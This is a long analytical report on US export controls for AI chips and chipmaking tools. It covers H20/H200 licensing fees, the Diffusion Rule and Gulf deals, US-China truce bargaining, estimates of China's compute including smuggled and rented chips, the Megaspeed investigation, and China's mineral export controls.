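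In July 2025, the Trump administration said it would grant licences for Nvidia's H20, three months after it began requiring them. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. *America First för AI-chip*, a report in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen, calls this a "tax", using quotation marks. The quotation marks are justified because no statute or regulation set the rate, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had still not put the arrangement into a regulation.

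In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. This charge is legally an import duty, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes it, although IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the proceeds. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, under a 1962 act that allows tariffs on national security grounds. He exempted chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States on their way to China.

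A direct shipment from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China would not incur a US import duty. So the licensing terms require the chips to go to the United States for testing first, where customs can collect the tariff before Nvidia sends them on to China. If Nvidia declared a batch at $100 million, the duty would be $25 million.

The US government had good legal reasons to avoid an ordinary export charge. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. The government therefore structured the H200 charge as a tariff, though it works as a price for permission to export. A court could reasonably question whether this structure makes the charge lawful, but Nvidia has little reason to sue over terms that let it sell.

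BIS set the other terms in January 2026. It agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP and is well over the limit. The applicant must also meet several conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm what the chip can do.
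- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the amount of computing power that the company has supplied to American customers with the same product.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the chips may not go to military users.

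The military condition and the performance limits serve the original security purpose, while the conditions on American supply give domestic customers priority. Congress had been considering a similar requirement in the GAIN AI Act. As Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* explains, that bill would have made exporters certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill.

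Officials had a security argument for selling the H200. Tom's Hardware reports that they came to believe controlled sales of an older chip could slow China's efforts to replace American technology, while the newest chips stayed out of reach. On this view, the sales keep China dependent on American chips, because a customer that keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to develop a substitute. That is a reason to sell older chips, but not a reason for the government to take a quarter of the money.

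The sales brought in little, because a supplier can charge for access only if the buyer still wants it on the supplier's terms. Beijing let only a few Chinese companies buy the H200 and capped the quantities. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by late 2026.

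### Access in return for alignment

Chips can also draw other governments closer to the United States. The Biden administration tried to do this with a single rule for the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, the UK and the Netherlands | No national quota |
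| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A quota for each country, with exemptions |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

The basic quota for a tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count toward a country's quota. In the rule's clearest exchange, a government could double that quota, adding 50,000 chips, by signing an agreement with Washington that brought its export controls and technology security into line with American policy.

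The rule would also have pushed tier 2 governments that wanted a large data centre towards American companies. An American cloud company could get a single approval to build in many tier 2 countries, where previously it might have needed a licence for each shipment. In return it had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in tier 1, with no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said this would make things easier for the big American providers.

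The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and began negotiating with countries one at a time. That month Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to align its security rules further with America's to keep chips from reaching third parties.

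The actual licences came later and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance was about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country. Negotiation thus gave a favoured partner more chips than the rule would have, but it also let Washington release them in stages and keep the rest as an incentive.

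Ereli compares these bargains, which bundle chips with investment, security guarantees and political alignment, to the arms diplomacy of the mid-twentieth century. G42's earlier history supports the comparison. The company began removing Chinese hardware in 2023 under American pressure, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it with the backing of both governments. The Gulf states also had leverage, because American companies badly wanted their money and cheap electricity.

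After the Gulf agreements, an executive order of July 2025 created a broader initiative, the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign buyers. The government can support selected packages with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

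In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration that brings together countries important to the supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and doesn't guarantee any signatory a fixed number of chips. A country that joins can hope for better treatment, but it has no legal claim if the United States later refuses a licence.

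### Pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

The United States also needs its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. It can stop its own companies from selling them, but China could buy from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan instead. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. Chinese factories turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to IO+, they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026 and now have more than 300.

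The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own export controls in 2023, and in return the United States let them keep control over their own exporters. When BIS extended the direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries that could impose such controls themselves. Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, names both countries as beneficiaries.

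Dutch and Japanese rules remain looser than America's. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while American toolmakers may not. Without constant maintenance, the machines break down or lose accuracy.

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press allied governments to match US limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would ban sales of advanced DUV machines to anyone in China and put stricter controls on five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the United States would extend the direct product rule to their companies'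 machines.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has called the extraterritorial parts of the act "unacceptable". The government wants to decide on exports itself, case by case. China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, which would still be a lot of business to lose because of another country's law. Critics in Europe also object that the United States would stop ASML from selling older machines to China while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips there for a fee.

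ASML's managers dislike the chokepoint theory as much as the policy. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a post in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, quotes what ASML vice-president Benschop told a journalist about the word "choke point": "When I learned that word, I thought, I don't want to be choked."

### Taiwan and South Africa

Taiwan, like the United States, has tried to use chip access as leverage. South Africa, which recognises the government in Beijing, told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria, and then downgraded it to a trade office. Taiwan responded in September 2025 by announcing that exporters would need approval to send 47 types of product, including chips, to South Africa, starting 60 days later.

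Taiwan suspended the plan within two days, after South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan's motive was unusually clear. It wanted better treatment for a diplomatic office, rather than to keep chips away from an army or a dangerous AI project. But the restriction covered chips in general and never took effect. The case shows that a smaller state will threaten to withhold chips in a diplomatic dispute, but it provides little evidence of whether the threat would have worked.

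### Chip controls in the US–China truce

Trade bargaining between the United States and China is the hardest case for the security explanation. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to China with a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. Both officials were running the policy, so their accounts are better evidence of its motives than an outsider's guess.

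The United States and China made a more formal exchange in the autumn. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they held at least a 50% stake. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. On 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) cites a White House fact sheet of 1 November that announced the US suspension before BIS put it into a regulation.

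The suspension was due to end in November 2026. That September the two governments extended the truce by two months, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts. Keeping the rule is useful in negotiations because the United States can offer to suspend it more than once.

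Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, described the policy differently on 25 September 2026, the day after a state dinner for Xi in Washington. He told CNBC that the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". China's list of results from the summit did not mention export controls. China had raised them regularly under Biden, and at AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024 its officials made progress conditional on the United States relaxing them, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times.

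Greer's statement is hard to reconcile with the suspension of the affiliates rule, which was extended along with the truce that Bessent announced in the same week. Perhaps Greer meant only that the United States would make no new concessions. He could also have meant that the affiliates rule was not a national security control, but if the original listings protect national security, a rule against evading them seems to do so too.

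The remote access rule is better evidence for Greer's side. BIS put it on public display on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An administration that treated every control as something to trade would probably have delayed this one until after the meeting or offered to drop it.

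But a domestic scandal had much to do with the timing. The Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump, asked about the dispute on the day the rule was released, suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him as saying it was unwise to insult China just before arriving there. So the administration issued one control at an awkward moment but held back others to protect its relationship with China.

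Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the first two meetings with a longer truce, a trade board, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and better communication about AI risks. None of the three meetings produced a published agreement to lift the main chip controls.

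The United States has traded concessions on when controls take effect, whether they cover subsidiaries, and access to older chips, but it has not traded access to its newest chips. The chips covered by that limit change as newer ones are released. Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Disagreement in Washington

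The United States has no single policy on chip access. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council pushed through the remote access rule although the Commerce Department appeared reluctant. Trump has spoken in favour of both restraint towards China and a ban on selling it Blackwells. He is close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed and returned 11 days later with Trump's help.

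James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei, quoted by CNA, sees the quarrel as more an internal power struggle than a confrontation with China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing does not really know whom in Washington to talk to. This uncertainty weakens chip access as a bargaining tool, since China has less reason to make concessions in return for a promise that another department might reverse.

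Congress mostly wants tighter controls, and it wants to take some of the decisions away from the president. In December 2026 congressional leaders cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland describes what they would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
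- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips, by location or by inventory checks.
- The MATCH Act would keep the period for negotiating with allies and then direct the administration to impose controls on foreign toolmakers. Its sponsors have softened the part on servicing, so that companies like ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

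None of the three was law when Eastland reported on them. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for about half a century.

The Chip Security Act would strengthen American control over chips by letting regulators learn where they are without relying on a foreign operator's word. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Days before lawmakers cleared the bills, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, which the US government could use for audits.

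The other two bills would limit what a president can bargain with. The administration can now write, suspend or relax a control by changing a regulation, as it did with the affiliates rule and the H200. If a statute prohibited selling Blackwell chips to China, a president could not offer them, and according to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act would prevent any administration from undoing the equipment controls on its own. Supporters see this as protection against trading security for soybean purchases or tariff concessions. But the United States could no longer relax those controls quickly in return for something it wanted more, such as supplies of rare earths.

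China may retaliate before the bills' effects are clear. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted by The Korea Times, says Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the Busan truce and would retaliate strongly. The truce and the suspension of the affiliates rule expire on 10 January 2027, shortly after a new Congress takes office with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

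## What the controls have achieved and how other states respond

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, but researchers can only estimate by how much. Nvidia and AMD report their legal sales to China, and Chinese chip designers disclose some of their shipments. Nobody reports how many chips smugglers bring in, and cloud companies don't publish how many they rent to Chinese customers. By one detailed estimate, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's AI computing power.

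That estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up four sources in April 2026:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
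| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known projects |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, but even it depends on the unit used. About 1.5 million of the imported chips were H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures peak arithmetic speed. The H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, so China is probably better equipped to serve users than the table suggests.

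In a second ChinaTalk analysis, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do. He also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. He admits that his method involves more guesswork and that both numbers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, so the total would equal about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to a similar figure, 1.8 million. But if the administration counted 8-bit operations, its total would equal only 800,000 H100s.

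China's share of the world total depends on whether you count the chips its companies own, the chips in the country or the chips its companies can use. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute from the leading chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of compute ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes chips rented abroad, is 14% of a world total of 20 million. The United States is far ahead on all three measures.

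### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, raising the rented share from 22% to 32%. The institute made this forecast before BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, so the 2027 figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen without the new rule.

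Some other estimates for 2026 are higher and some are lower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that rentals could add at least 60% to China's compute, which would make them about 38% of the new total. In April, ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third. In November, it used a new model and lowered its estimate to about a fifth in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Because the model changed, the drop is not evidence that Chinese companies are renting less.

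Rented chips matter more for training the most advanced models than for other work, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips are. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of the compute China can use for such training. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The distance between Beijing and Johor should hardly matter for training, because chips exchange most of their data with other chips in the same cluster. In April ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could do large training runs on rented chips abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

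Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and concluded that the companies had developed them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. This is one researcher's inference from the models, and it can't show whether each company rented or smuggled the chips.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate how many chips are smuggled by assigning a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of smuggling networks or the size of a shipment. A computer then picks values at random thousands of times and calculates a total each time. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, got a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000, according to ChinaTalk.

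A single new case can considerably change estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. For the whole period through 2025, Epoch AI's median is 660,000 and ChinaTalk's is 452,000, though each is well within the other's range. Smuggling has clearly been large, but it is much harder to tell whether it is growing, because better policing also brings more cases to light.

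### Megaspeed

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company with Chinese cloud customers. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a chronology that the US Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

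The US government blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, together with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over possible diversion. It has not announced charges against Megaspeed.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The newspaper later claimed that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

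Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In a statement first issued in December 2025 and quoted in NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no evidence of violations. BIS has not confirmed this, and the government later blacklisted the company, which is hard to reconcile with its claim. Alibaba also disputes the listing of Apex and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

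Reuters has since reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. The contracts were worth $13.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. One entry is a $1.52 billion Apex-linked order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The records contain no evidence that hardware reached China and don't show who used the computing power.

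Much of this business may therefore have been legal before the remote access rule. Megaspeed's contracts with Apex were for computing power in data centres abroad. If they covered nothing else, the case is better evidence of the gap in the rules than of smuggling.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slow enforcement is. At least 22 months passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting, and Megaspeed signed deals worth billions of dollars in the meantime. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The department points to its record elsewhere. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations, and Commerce claims an 18-fold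 increase in export control penalties since the Biden administration.

### Chinese chips in place of American ones

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, leaving nearly 80% to Chinese companies led by Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both can be right because Huawei and its domestic rivals are taking over a market that is small by world standards and that American companies have largely had to leave.

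Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's table. Its main chip in the table, the Ascend 910C, has about 77% of an H100's rated speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the chip performs only 60% as well as an H100. On that measure, the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs would be worth 390,000 H100s rather than the 499,000 in ChinaTalk's count.

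Quantity is the bigger problem. China cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory. Epoch also estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Huawei is more optimistic and says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on another Huawei chip, the Ascend 950, in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software, and rewriting their programs for Huawei's chips takes time. If DeepSeek trains a leading model on Huawei chips, that will be better evidence of substitution than Chinese chipmakers' market shares, which rise whenever American companies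 can't sell.

Licensed H200s did little to change this balance. ChinaTalk left them out of its April count because the orders were still unconfirmed. Nvidia's later charge for unsold stock suggests that it delivered far fewer chips than it had prepared for, though the charge doesn't show how many.

### What American suppliers lost

*Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) reports that Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong in its 2025 financial year. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly spent another $16 billion on H20s, apparently because they expected tighter American rules. Those purchases overstate normal demand, but they indicate how much business is at stake.

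*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, is the best-known econometric study of losses across many suppliers. It covers American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries.

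The study covers export controls on many kinds of goods, so it can't isolate the effect of controls on AI chips. A fall in share prices also reflects the losses investors expected, which may differ from the companies' actual losses. Even so, the results contradict the common hope that suppliers can easily sell elsewhere. Nvidia is an exception because demand for its chips in the rest of the world has been strong.

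### Months behind, or self-reliant

Supporters argue that the controls keep Chinese developers months behind American ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, and that this alone would put its models about 13 months ahead. Heffernan reports in *United States vs China* (2026) that the institute puts the actual lead at 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. China rejects American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

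The controls can be credited with this lead only if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought enough chips to close much of the gap. Their H20 purchases in early 2025 suggest that they would have bought many more chips, but they also have less money than their American competitors. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while China's main four will spend about $102 billion. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn roughly a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

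So China would probably have less compute even without export controls. It is hard to say how much less, because spending and controls affect each other. A company can't spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell it, and investors have less reason to fund a developer that can't get chips. The 16-fold gap results from both spending and controls, so attributing all of it to the controls would exaggerate their effect.

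Critics say the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry, and that Washington will lose its leverage once Chinese companies no longer need American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 is China's growing confidence in its own chips. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, observes that Chinese developers short of compute have responded with their own innovations.

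This argument holds only if China would have gone on buying American chips had Washington let it. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and in 2025 and 2026 it restricted purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Both facts suggest that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to go along with it. Before 2022, a company such as Alibaba had little to gain from buying a slower domestic chip with worse software. Now it might have no choice. The critics are therefore probably right that the controls sped up China's push for self-reliance, even if they are wrong that the controls caused it.

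The case that the controls give the United States leverage is weaker, at least so far. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Chinese companies can increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, which makes a threat to withhold older American chips less effective. These companies still rely heavily on foreign technology for the largest training runs and for memory.

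Measurements of the models don't settle the dispute, partly because they measure different things. Stanford's AI Index uses ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Press reports usually describe this as a gap of 2.7%, a figure that Fudan University repeats in its summary of the index. The percentage has little meaning, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. What matters is the difference of 39 points, which can be turned into the chance that a user prefers the American model:

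1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Users would choose the American model about 56 times out of 100. That lead is small, but many questions on the site are too easy to reveal a difference between two strong models.

Harder tests show a bigger gap. A joint US–UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the latest American models. The Institute for Progress's 6.5-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, although commentators keep describing China as catching up.

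The controls have therefore done more to limit the amount of compute in China than to hold back Chinese models. Despite a 16-fold disadvantage in training compute, Chinese models lag American ones by about half a year, because Chinese developers can rent chips, learn from American models and use their own chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk forecasts that the remote access rule could add six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, but the department's handling of Megaspeed is a reason to doubt that it will.

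### Chinese controls on minerals

China has answered the chip controls by restricting exports of materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 36% of the world's mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in power electronics and radio-frequency chips, germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre, and antimony in flame retardants and ammunition.

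China started with licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and later added antimony. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, it banned exports of all three to the United States. It then turned to rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. By the end of November 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

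| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing since 2023 | Gallium, germanium and, later, antimony | In force |
| December 2024 notice, first clause | Goods with civilian and military uses, if they are for the US military | In force |
| December 2024 notice, second clause | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
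| April 2025 controls | Seven rare earth elements | Not part of the suspension |
| October 2025 controls | More rare earth materials, and materials for lithium batteries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China renewed each for about two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who points out that China has paused only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. Its general licensing system remains. An American company that wants gallium still needs a Chinese official to approve the shipment, much as a Chinese company needs approval from BIS for an H200.

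Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that China's December 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got their metals through third countries. Chip controls have led to similar rerouting of chips to China. New mines and refineries would give American buyers an alternative, but Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) expected none to reach significant output within a year. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

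China has been more careful since then. Its commerce ministry said the remote access rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, but about a week later, on 24 November, it extended the pause on the minerals ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needs to stop further American controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. She thinks reimposing the rare earth controls would end the truce.

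The short extension keeps the threat alive, because in January China can bring back either set of controls simply by not renewing its suspension.

### Chinese limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing has also restricted its own companies. In 2025 it told the largest technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, both designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba announces partnership with Nvidia despite Beijing's bans*. The H200 limits of 2026 followed the same policy. They give Huawei and its rivals guaranteed customers, and they reduce the harm the United States could do by cutting off supply again.

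The controls burden Chinese AI developers, who must use weaker chips or rent better ones abroad. Alibaba is an example of how a company can adapt. It entered a partnership with Nvidia that covers software, and announced new data centres in Malaysia, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and several other countries. Meanwhile, its subsidiary Apex was arranging for computing power through Megaspeed. The purchase limits and the remote access rule now both push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips, which may be one reason Beijing has responded mildly to the rule so far.

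### Malaysia and its neighbours

Southeast Asian countries have benefited from hosting data centres for Chinese customers, and Malaysia is central to this business. A cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and the American company Oracle was the largest single uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. Another Malaysian data centre, A201, is due to open in 2027 and is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

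Malaysia has used its own law against smuggling. In July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to give at least 30 days' notice. The ministry based the requirement on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets it control goods not on its regular list. Malaysian officials can therefore stop a shipment to China for breaching Malaysian law, without enforcing an American regulation.

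The permit requirement covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese customer uses over a network. In the Johor example, the owner would need a Malaysian permit to send its 1,000 H200s to China, but not to rent them to the same Chinese company. This suited Malaysia, which could show Washington that it was acting on smuggling while its data centres kept their Chinese customers.

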